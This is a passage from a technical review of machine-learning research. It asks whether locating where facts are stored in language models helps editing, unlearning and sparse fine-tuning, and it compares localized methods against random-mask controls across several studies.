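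The main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, a layer with a strong tracing effect for a fact should give a high rewrite score for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

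They then calculated how much of the variation in edit success each variable explains. The paraphrase score is the same measure applied to reworded prompts.

| Known before the edit | Variation explained, rewrite score | Variation explained, paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect for this fact and layer | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

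The layer number predicts the rewrite score almost perfectly and requires no analysis of the fact. Adding the tracing results improves the prediction by 0.1 points. For choosing which layer to edit in this model, the trivial rule "always edit layer 6" is a better guide than tracing each fact.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the layer number may mostly distinguish the last layer from the rest. These high scores also left tracing very little variation to predict among the other eight layers, which is a ceiling effect. Picking one of those eight at random would have worked nearly as well on this measure as choosing layer 6.

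The paraphrase score can vary more. The layer explains much less of that variation, but tracing still adds only 2.4 percentage points. On a third measure, whether the edit leaves facts about similar subjects unchanged, the layer and the tracing effect together explain only 1.5% of the variation. The best layer also depends on the measure. Later layers did better at preserving the subject's other properties, while earlier layers did better on most other measures.

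Hase and colleagues tried several ways to find a stronger link between tracing and editing. In 74 cases the trace was concentrated in a few layers, which should make the location clearer, but adding tracing to the layer number raised the explained variation in the rewrite score only from 92.7% to 92.9%. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them. The link was strongest in an artificial task that copies the set-up of tracing, in which the edit has to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to what the layer number explained.

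They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. An edit to another layer can then override the stored answer as the signal passes through the network. *The Anatomy of an Edit* compares the computations in a model after successful and failed edits. Across several editing methods, attention in the middle and late layers mainly promoted the new answer. An edit to an MLP may therefore depend on parts of the model that the edit did not change.

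### One fact, several sets of neurons

The early studies assumed that a fact has a location. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Localization* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) by asking for the same fact in different words. They located knowledge neurons separately for each wording and calculated a consistency score, which is the number of neurons found for more than one wording divided by the number found for any wording. If two wordings each give 20 neurons and share four, the score is 4/36, or 0.11.

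A fact counts as inconsistent if its score falls below a threshold. In LLaMA3-8B, three localization methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, and a different way of setting it gave 70% for LLaMA3-8B. The scores themselves are more informative. With the original knowledge-neuron method, they averaged 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and only 0.16 for the consistent ones.

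Even an overlap of 0.03 is far above chance. LLaMA3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than 0.001 neurons on average. Some of the overlap could come from neurons that respond to almost any prompt, which a random draw from the whole model doesn't control for. Still, few of the neurons found for one wording are also found for another.

This matters for editing. Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting the weights of the located neurons to zero. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, they got these scores, where 1 is best:

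| Neurons deleted | Original wording erased | Other wordings erased | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Strong and steady across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Deleting the neurons for one wording left the fact accessible through the others. Deleting the neurons for every wording affected the other wordings too, but doubled the model's perplexity. Chen and colleagues' own method, in the third row, selects neurons whose scores are high on average across the wordings and vary little. It kept most of the benefit with much less damage, so better localization did improve the edit. However, none of the rows is compared with deleting the same number of random neurons, so the second method may do more damage than the first simply because it deletes many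 more neurons.

Chen and colleagues did use random neurons in a separate experiment, where they raised or lowered activations instead of changing weights. The neurons found for one wording of a question affected the answer to that wording more than an equal number of unrelated random neurons did. For inconsistent facts, they also had much more effect than the neurons found for other wordings. Chen and colleagues conclude that such neurons are tied to a particular question rather than to a fact. Suppressing attention lowered the activations of the knowledge neurons but barely changed those of other, randomly chosen neurons, so recall also depends on attention selecting the right neurons.

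*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that edits to knowledge neurons often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse.

Broader concepts may be easier to locate than single facts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode one concrete concept. They projected the vectors onto the model's vocabulary to see which words each one promotes. Their benchmark, ConceptVectors, covers hundreds of concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge when the model ran. Disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the model harder to trick into revealing it. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison with random vectors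 from the same layers.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can help to edit it. The paper distinguishes two stages of recall: early MLPs look up facts about a subject and add them to its internal representation, then later components extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so it may be biased towards the later stage. An edit there could block one route to the answer but leave the knowledge accessible by another.

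To find the lookup stage for athletes and their sports, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the correct sport from the model's activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they edited the MLPs in those layers. For a more varied set of facts, they first found the components that act directly on the answer, then the MLPs that feed those components. In both cases, they fine-tuned only the selected parts.

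Guo and colleagues used four controls:

- Random trains randomly chosen components, with the same number of parameters as the lookup selection.
- Random-MLPs trains a random selection of MLP components.
- All-MLPs trains every MLP.
- Nonlocalized trains the whole model.

Nearly every selection worked on prompts in the training format, but the selections differed on multiple-choice questions. After edits to athletes' sports, the lookup selection led the others by more than 40 points in choosing the new answer. It also did best on multiple-choice questions about the more varied facts, ahead of all four controls. Its lead was less consistent on reworded prompts, where the Random control did better in one of the tasks.

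In a second test, the edited model was retrained on the correct sports of half the athletes and then tested on the other half. The model recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits guided by the lookup selection. Guo and colleagues describe all four controls as competitive on this test. Much of the 43-point gap therefore reflects causal tracing's poor performance, since even a random or unrestricted choice of parameters did better.

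Their results for unlearning the sport of every basketball player show why the controls need a close look. The table gives the model's accuracy on these players, so lower is better:

| Parameters trained | Original format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Attribution patching (a fast approximation of causal tracing) | 0.0% | 76.7% |
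| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |

Editing random components did very badly on the multiple-choice test, but the model hadn't unlearned the sport in the original format either. Because the training itself failed, the multiple-choice result tells us little about how well an edit to random components would generalize. Poor tuning may be the cause. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended strongly on which parameters they trained, but they searched for it only with the lookup selection, causal tracing and the whole model. They reused the settings chosen for causal tracing on the random components, and those chosen for the lookup selection on the random MLPs.

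The whole model and all the MLPs are fairer comparisons here, since both did unlearn the original format. The lookup selection beat them by 8.6 and 16.9 points on multiple choice, but guessing among four sports would give 25%, so all three results are near or below chance. The score may be lower because the model has learned to avoid the word "basketball", not because it knows less about the players.

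Guo and colleagues say their work qualifies Hase and colleagues' result, but the two can be reconciled. Hase and colleagues tested whether choosing a layer by tracing each fact separately works better than editing a fixed layer. Guo and colleagues used the same set of early layers for all the athletes in a model, which is also a fixed choice. Their evidence supports editing the lookup layers but doesn't show that each fact needs its own location.

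A simpler explanation also remains untested. Random-MLPs controls for the type of component, but it can select MLPs from anywhere in the network, while the lookup MLPs for athletes are consecutive and early in the network. A rule such as "train the first few MLPs" would select almost the same parameters without classifiers. If this rule worked as well, the advantage would come from editing early layers, regardless of what those layers do.

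## Does restricting unlearning to the right parameters help?

Unlearning aims to remove what a model learned from part of its training data, such as personal details or hazardous knowledge, while leaving its other abilities intact. The surest way is to retrain the model without that data, but this takes far too much computation for a large language model. Researchers therefore adjust the trained model, and many adjust only the parameters that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. In the best-controlled experiments so far, training those parameters hasn't made models forget more selectively than training random ones. It is still unclear whether training the chosen parameters makes the forgetting last longer.

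### How localized unlearning works

An unlearning method needs two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should no longer know, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, write the goal as finding parameters θ that minimize

ℓ_f(θ) + λ · ℓ_r(θ).

The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model forgets, the retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them.

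Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient difference reverses training on the forget set, which raises the error there without limit, and trains normally on the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) shrinks each forget example's gradient as the model forgets it. If r is the current probability of an unwanted answer divided by its original probability, NPO multiplies that example's gradient by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where β is a constant. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely. SimNPO, a variant, uses only the current probability, adjusted for the length of the answer.

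Localized unlearning adds a mask, so that only the selected parameters can change. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), most methods select them by the gradient of a loss. WAGLE, for example, gives weight i the score

Sᵢ = θᵢ · fᵢ − (1/γ) · rᵢ · fᵢ,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses, and γ is a constant. It trains the weights with the largest scores, ignoring the sign. The first term is the first-order Taylor score for the forget loss, and Jia and colleagues derive the second from the requirement that the model stay good at the retain set. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, they set γ to 10⁻⁶. For a weight of 0.02, the second term is then larger than the first unless the retain gradient is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. So on TOFU the score probably favours weights that affect both losses, which is an odd way to pick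 out knowledge that only the forget set contains.

### Is it the location or the restriction?

Localized methods often do better than training the whole model. *CLUE* (2025) reports that five localized methods preserved more general ability and more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep than three methods that fine-tune every weight, and attributes this to localization. But localized methods also train far fewer parameters, which alone might limit the damage. Comparing them with a random mask of the same size separates the two explanations.

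Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, ran this control for unlearning hazardous biological knowledge and for unlearning induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They located the weight matrices that mattered most for each task and trained only those. Their random selection had the same number of matrices and the same ratio of attention to MLP matrices. "Forgotten" is the error rate on the unlearned task, and "kept" is accuracy on a separate set of science questions.

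| Parameters trained | Biology, forgotten | Biology, kept | Induction, forgotten | Induction, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

On induction, restricting unlearning to the located matrices gained 8.2 points of forgetting over unlearning on the whole model, and restricting it to random matrices gained 7.9. On biology, the located matrices beat the random ones by 2.0 points of forgetting and 1.6 points of retained accuracy. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by how training moves a task around inside the network. Attention matrices change roles a lot during training, so locations found beforehand soon go out of date, while MLPs change less. The table has no error bars, so leads of one or two points could also be due to chance.

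Jia and colleagues had reported a clearer win for WAGLE over a random mask. On TOFU with NPO, the two masks gave almost the same forgetting score (0.960 for WAGLE and 0.955 for random), but the model kept much more of its other knowledge with WAGLE (0.619 against 0.423). With two other forget losses, WAGLE was ahead on both measures by 0.004 to 0.039. When they used a trivial rule instead, training only the weights that magnitude pruning or Wanda would keep, NPO barely made the model forget.

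Those scores describe each model only at the end of training, though. Once forgetting is close to its maximum, further training can keep damaging the model without raising the forgetting score. The model trained with the random mask may therefore have low utility only because it was trained too long or too fast.

### Comparing whole curves

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using two measures to compare methods over the whole course of forgetting.

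AUES is based on extraction strength. If a model given a question needs at least the first k tokens of an n-token answer to complete the rest word for word, its extraction strength on that answer is 1 − k/n. A model that needs 5 of 20 tokens therefore scores 0.75. Forget strength is one minus the average extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength is the average on the retain set. Lee and colleagues unlearn until forget strength is nearly 1, then blend the parameters of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions. They plot retain strength against forget strength for each blend and take the area under the curve. Perfect unlearning would score 1, while a model that started with an extraction strength of 1 on both sets and lost both at the same rate would score 0.5.

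MU95 uses the same kind of blending. It measures how good the forgetting is at the point where the model's general utility has dropped to 95% of its original level. TOFU scores forgetting with a statistical test of whether the model's answers differ from those of a model that never saw the forget set. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so they are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

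Lee and colleagues applied both measures to three localization methods. Each method chose 10% of the value vectors, which are the columns of the MLP down-projections, one per neuron. The Activations method ranks each vector by its length times how strongly its neuron responds. MemFlex picks vectors with a large gradient on the forget set, unless the gradient on the retain set points in nearly the same direction. WAGLE scores single weights, so Lee and colleagues averaged its scores over each vector. They trained each selection with NPO on the TOFU forget set and set its learning rate separately so that it reached the required amount of forgetting.

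| Selection | LLaMA-3.1-8B, AUES | LLaMA-3.1-8B, MU95 | OLMo2-7B, AUES | OLMo2-7B, MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three draws | 0.529 ± 0.005 | −14.87 ± 0.33 | 0.582 ± 0.001 | −14.13 ± 0.22 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random vectors came first in every column. On LLaMA, their AUES lead over WAGLE was smaller than the standard deviation between random draws, so the two are effectively tied. On OLMo2, their lead over the best non-random method was 0.040, forty times the standard deviation.

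The random draws weren't layer-matched, so the methods may have lost because of how they split their choices between layers.

Averaging WAGLE's scores over whole vectors might also have weakened it. Lee and colleagues tested this on LLaMA by selecting single weights, as in the original method, and WAGLE's AUES was 0.532 against 0.536 for random selection. They also tried two other changes. Selecting 5% of the vectors gave 0.526 for WAGLE and 0.521 for random, and using RMU, a forget loss that scrambles the model's activations on forget-set text, gave 0.498 and 0.493. WAGLE had the worse MU95 in all three tests. The single-weight test selected 80% of the weights, following the original procedure, so the WAGLE and random selections overlapped heavily. This overlap could hide most of a real advantage, but it wouldn't explain WAGLE's worse MU95.

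### Unlearning where the facts were planted

The three methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To find out whether the right ones would have helped, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, letting every parameter change.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those.
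3. They unlearned the forget set by changing either the same vectors (the oracle) or a different random 10% with no vectors in common.

The table compares a disjoint random baseline with perfect localization, giving the average AUES over five seeds, each with its own pair of masks. Weighted gradient ascent is a gentler version of running training backwards, and DPO here rewards the model for answering "I don't know".

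| Forget loss | LLaMA, random | LLaMA, oracle | OLMo2, random | OLMo2, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The oracle was ahead in four of the eight comparisons and behind in the other four. On MU95, it was ahead in five. All the p-values were above 0.3. A smaller experiment with 2,025 invented personal records had a similar result.

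Unlearning can work on the wrong vectors because an MLP's output is the sum of its value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Suppose that training on a fact added a change d to one neuron's vector, and that on the relevant question this neuron has an activation of 2 and another neuron has an activation of 1. Subtracting 2d from the second neuron's vector exactly cancels the effect of the addition on that question, without changing the first vector. The cancellation fails on any text where the two activations have a different ratio, which could cause more side effects than editing the first vector. But unlearning could change a tenth of all the vectors, and it evidently produced a combination of changes whose side effects were no worse than the oracle's.

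Lee and colleagues also considered whether the forget losses were to blame, because these losses act only on the model's final output and don't determine where training ends up, even within the right region. They instead trained the model to match every MLP's output to what it was before the model saw the forget set. The random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted vectors could.

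Ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to a tenth of the vectors, so a naturally trained model could behave differently from the one in this experiment. The experiment used 10% partly because the model then learned the forget set about as well as it did when every parameter was trainable.

### What can five seeds show?

The p-values are weaker evidence of equality than they seem. For AUES, Lee and colleagues calculated them by randomly swapping points between the oracle's curve and the random curve, one blend at a time. All the points on a curve come from blending the same two models, so they aren't independent. The test also doesn't measure how much the result would change with new masks, which is what the five seeds are for.

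A test across seeds would count how often the oracle wins. With five pairs, the one-sided p-value can be no smaller than 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, so five seeds are enough to detect an advantage that appears every time but not a slight one.

The size of the differences is more useful. If the published differences compare the two masks seed by seed, they imply a 90% interval for the oracle's lead of roughly −0.015 to 0.029 with weighted gradient ascent on LLaMA, and −0.007 to 0.009 with NPO on OLMo2. None of the eight intervals exceeds 0.03, and the average lead over all eight comparisons is almost exactly zero. Lee and colleagues set no equivalence margin in advance, so readers must choose their own. For scale, the three localization methods in the first experiment differed from one another by 0.034 on both models. The results from five seeds therefore make a large benefit from perfect localization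 unlikely, at least on this measure, but a small benefit is still possible.

Their experiments also don't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge from the parameters, because both measures test only what the model knows straight after unlearning. A model can stop giving an answer while its parameters still contain most of what it needs to produce it, and later training may then bring the answer back.

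### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built a test that also covers this question. They divided 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of a language model's weights, chosen individually across attention and MLP layers. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text in the same training run could change any weight. Three groups supply the forget set and the other three supply the retain set. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters this way. Neither model memorized the details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

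Since they know where the data went, they can measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights. They score every weight by how much it changed and calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget-set mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. If two weights in the mask changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and three outside it changed by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the weight in the mask changed more in five of the six possible pairs. The AUC is then 5/6, or 0.83. Changes unrelated to the mask give an AUC of 0.5. They calculate several versions of the score, such as one that measures whether a change reverses the planted data's effect on the weight, and report the highest AUC.

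The tests included SimNPO, which trains the whole model, and two localized methods: MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which rewrites down-projections in a few early and middle layers. For comparison, an oracle used gradient difference and could change only the weights in the forget-set mask. These are the results for email addresses on the 1B model:

| Method | Forget-set tokens still right | Retain-set tokens right | AUC |
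|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

With so many weights, SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 is unlikely to be luck, but it is barely above the 0.5 expected from ignoring the mask. The oracle's 0.915 follows from its design. Its AUC would have been 1 if every weight in the mask had changed. If 17% of those weights did not change, they would tie with the unchanged weights outside the mask, and the AUC would be 1 − 0.17/2, or 0.915.

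Elsewhere in the results, methods with almost no localization precision forgot as well as the oracle or better. After unlearning with MemFlex, which had an AUC of 0.500, the 7B model still got 1.6% of the email tokens right, the same as with the oracle. For phone numbers, it got 1.1% right with SimNPO and 11.0% with the oracle. SimNPO lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, but neither the oracle nor MemFlex ever lowered it by more than 1.5, so precise localization isn't the only way to avoid such damage.

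Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other personal records and counted how many of the erased profiles came back. A large share returned after MemFlex and AlphaEdit. The fewest email addresses returned after the oracle, and the researchers conclude that precise targeting can make erasure more robust. The pattern was less consistent in the other fields. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO was as robust as the oracle, and no phone numbers came back after MemFlex on the 7B model.

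### The control that LACUNA lacks

The oracle differs from SimNPO in which weights it changes, how many it changes, and which forget loss it uses. It changes at most 15% of the weights that could hold planted data, while SimNPO changes the whole model. Any of these differences could explain why the erasure lasted. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices apply gradient difference to a random mask of the same size.

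That control would be easy to add, because the six groups use only 30% of the available weights. The random mask should come from the other 70%. If it came from the retain-set groups, unlearning would overwrite the weights holding knowledge that should be kept, which would unfairly favor the oracle. The oracle and the random mask would each need their own learning rate, and both would have to reach the same level of forgetting before the recovery test.

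If the erased profiles returned no more often with the random mask than with the oracle, the oracle's durability would come from the gradient difference loss or from changing few weights. If they returned much more often with the random mask, the location of the changed weights would matter for durability, even if it makes no difference to the answers straight after unlearning. Also running gradient difference on all the weights would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the restriction.

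Fact-editing experiments provide some related evidence. When Guo and colleagues retrained edited models on half of the facts, edits to the fact-lookup layers resisted recovery best, and far better than edits guided by causal tracing. But they edited whole components of naturally trained models, so their result can't replace the missing run.

### When the stored location is the wrong choice

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, asked whether knowing where a fact is stored helps to choose between two places to intervene. They planted invented facts in a 7-billion-parameter model, either in its own weights or in LoRA matrices added to them. A localization score distinguished the two storage places almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. They then used NPO to unlearn each of 36 targets in each place, training about six million parameters each time. Intervening where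 the fact was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the targets.

LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 targets, so the rule "always train LoRA" would have been right 35 times. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the 18 pairs in the design suggest, then agreement had to be near chance, at 17 or 19 out of 36, however good the localization was. The experiment shows that a better way of intervening can matter more than where a fact is stored. Unlike Lee and colleagues' experiment, it doesn't compare the right location with a wrong one of the same kind.

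Qian and colleagues propose scoring each column of a down-projection by the estimated effects of one small step of the planned unlearning update. They subtract the estimated harm to behaviour worth keeping from the estimated gain in forgetting, then divide by the estimated effect on neutral text. The best columns depend on the forget loss. On a dataset derived from TOFU, the sets chosen for two such losses, NPO and SimNPO, shared only about a quarter of their columns.

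### How far do the studies conflict?

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from restricting unlearning to the right location, while Boglioni and colleagues argue that there is one. Both studies measured how much a model forgets straight away, and on that question LACUNA's results fit those of Lee and colleagues, since methods that largely ignored the planted weights could still suppress the answers. The disagreement is about whether erasure lasts. Only Boglioni and colleagues ran a recovery test, but they did so without the right control, which Lee and colleagues had used.

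The two oracles also had different advantages. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, training on the retain set had changed every parameter, including the vectors that later received the forget set. In LACUNA, the retained profiles had their own weights, which the oracle couldn't damage.

Qian and colleagues provide a partial bridge, because they ran ten ways of choosing columns, including a random choice, on both kinds of data. They judged each by its forgetting minus the damage to other knowledge. This is where three of the ten finished:

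| Data and forget loss | Random | WAGLE | MemFlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU-derived, NPO | 3rd | 10th | 8th |
| TOFU-derived, SimNPO | 3rd | 10th | 9th |
| LACUNA, NPO | 9th | 3rd | 2nd |
| LACUNA, SimNPO | 10th | 7th | 1st |

On TOFU, random columns beat most of the localization methods, which agrees with the results of Lee and colleagues. Even the new score, with the selected columns fixed throughout training, beat random columns by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO. On LACUNA, almost every method beat random columns, and the new score averaged 4.19 against 3.07.

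LACUNA plants its data in known weights, but its masks pick those weights one by one at random, while these methods had to choose whole columns. Outside the last two blocks, where no data was planted, each column of 4,096 weights has about 614 in the forget-set mask, give or take 23. No choice of columns can therefore contain a much larger share of the planted weights than a random one, so the data having a location doesn't by itself explain why localization works on LACUNA. The methods may have found columns whose planted weights had changed the most, or columns that are good places to intervene.

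## Are the most important parameters the best ones to fine-tune?

Fine-tuning every weight of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so researchers look for ways to train only a few. For weights inside ordinary layers, the evidence is mostly against the idea that the ones a model relies on most, as measured by an attribution score, are also the ones most worth adjusting. Training randomly chosen weights has worked about as well as training selected ones when the learning rate suited the random weights, and training only a model's largest weights has ruined the model. Choosing whole experts by subject has beaten random choice, though not in every comparison.

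### Sparse fine-tuning and LoRA

Sparse fine-tuning trains only the weights that a mask selects. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, the method that Lu and colleagues used to repair models after removing layers. *LoRA* (2021) introduced it with this update to a weight matrix W, in which training changes only B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA.

If W has m rows and n columns, B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix. The rank r is small, often 8, and the constant α scales the update. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries, while B and A together have 32,768 when r = 8. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA trained 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, used a third of the memory, and performed as well or better.

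A sparse mask lets a few entries change independently, whereas LoRA can change every entry, but the changes depend on one another. With r = 1, for example, multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (3, 0, 1) gives an update with rows (3, 0, 1) and (6, 0, 2). Training can change these numbers, but one row of the update will always be a multiple of the other.

### How few numbers does fine-tuning need?

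Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how far the number of trainable values can fall. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

P is a fixed random matrix, so each number in z moves all the weights in a random direction. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the shortest length of z that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The language model RoBERTa has more than 100 million weights, but 200 numbers were enough for MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

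The 90% standard is fairly loose, since a score of 81 meets it when full fine-tuning scores 90. But the 200 directions were chosen at random rather than for their importance. If so few random directions contain a good solution, good solutions must be common, which leaves less for a selection method to add.

### Random masks with high learning rates

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, applied the same idea to single weights. They chose random weights in the query and value projections of each attention layer, trained those, and froze everything else. They tested three sizes of OPT, an older family of language models, on 11 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. The table gives average scores over three runs, with the share of trainable weights counted against the whole model:

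| Weights trained | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 62.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.1 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.6 | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.0 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

Random masks that left 0.1% of the weights trainable matched full fine-tuning and LoRA at every model size. Xu and Zhang note that larger models tolerate sparser masks, but the same percentage also amounts to more weights in a larger model. With about 130,000 trainable weights, which is 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, all three models scored within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning.

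Earlier research had usually treated random masking as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang got better results by searching for the best learning rate, from 0.000001 to 0.1, separately for each method, task and sparsity. On the largest model, full fine-tuning did best at 0.00001 or below, and LoRA usually at 0.0001 or 0.001. Random masks usually needed 0.001 when training 0.1% of the weights and 0.1 when training 0.001%. The other methods quickly diverged at 0.1. Training the sparsest masks at LoRA's best rate would have made random selection appear to fail. These masks might have done better still above 0.1, the highest rate in the search.

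Xu and Zhang explain the high learning rates with a linear model. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and training has to raise the total by 1. If every weight can change, each has to move by 0.0001. If only 100 can change, each has to move by 0.01, a hundred times as far, so training at the old learning rate is too slow.

The higher rate is also safe in this example. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature λ equals the number of trainable weights, and gradient descent is stable at rates below 2/λ. The limit is therefore 0.0002 with 10,000 trainable weights and 0.02 with 100. More generally, Xu and Zhang prove that a random mask that leaves a share p of the weights trainable reduces the curvature to roughly p times its former value.

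Their measurements on real models fit this account. With sparser masks, the loss was flatter and the weights ended further from their starting values. Low learning rates caught up when training lasted longer. However, the stability limit applies to plain gradient descent, and the experiments used AdamW, which scales its steps differently.

On some of the 11 tasks, the methods' scores hardly differed. On the reading test ReCoRD, the smallest model with 0.001% of its weights trainable did best at the lowest learning rate, which must have left it almost unchanged. It scored 51.2, against 50.8 for full fine-tuning. On SQuAD, where the model has to write out its answers, the same sparsity lowered the score from 62.4 to 41.9. The number of trainable weights also mattered more when there was more training data. With all 27,300 examples of another reading test, MultiRC, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2 with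 full fine-tuning, 80.1 with 0.1% of the weights and 72.2 with 0.001%.

Xu and Zhang didn't compare random masks with masks chosen by importance. Choosing weights by importance can add little where random masks already match full fine-tuning, but it might still help at the sparsest settings. With 0.001% of OPT-13B's weights trainable, grouping those weights along columns instead of scattering them lowered the model's average score from 75.2 to 71.5.

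### Random masks inside LoRA

Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, compared random and chosen masks within LoRA. Their method, Partial-LoRA, works as follows:

1. Score the rows and columns of each pretrained weight matrix, either by how much they contribute to the matrix's main directions or by a gradient score such as SNIP's.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring ones until the model's accuracy on a few examples of the task drops below 90% of its original level.
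3. Record how many rows and columns are left in each layer.
4. Choose that many at random, and train a LoRA update that can change only the entries where they cross.

A variant called Targeted-LoRA trains the rows and columns that survived step 2. Partial-LoRA is in effect its layer-matched random baseline, so the comparison tests whether the parts of a model that are most important to keep are also the best ones to train.

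In experiments by Damirchi and colleagues, choosing the most important parameters to fine-tune worked no better than choosing parameters at random. On seven image datasets, with at most 16 training examples per class, the image model CLIP averaged 81.78% with random selection, 81.48% with targeted selection and 81.42% with unrestricted LoRA. Each result is the average of the best five of 20 runs with different seeds and learning rates, so each method could use a learning rate that suited it. They give no error bars for these averages, and a gap of 0.3 points could be noise. When they trained on four full datasets, random selection was again slightly ahead, at 87.53% against 87.28%.

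They also inverted the masks, training the rows and columns that Targeted-LoRA leaves out. The average was 81.08%, only 0.4 points lower than with the targeted masks. The inverted masks had more trainable parameters, which may have made up for a worse selection.

Damirchi and colleagues conclude that the number of weights trained in each layer matters more than which ones they are. They have better evidence that the exact weights matter little than that the split between layers matters. On one dataset, they could remove many of the trainable parameters without a significant loss when they gave every layer the same share. With three larger language models, Partial-LoRA beat Xu and Zhang's random masks in 11 of 12 comparisons. But Partial-LoRA often trained more parameters and had LoRA's low-rank structure, so its split between layers may not explain its advantage.

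### Training the weights a model can't lose

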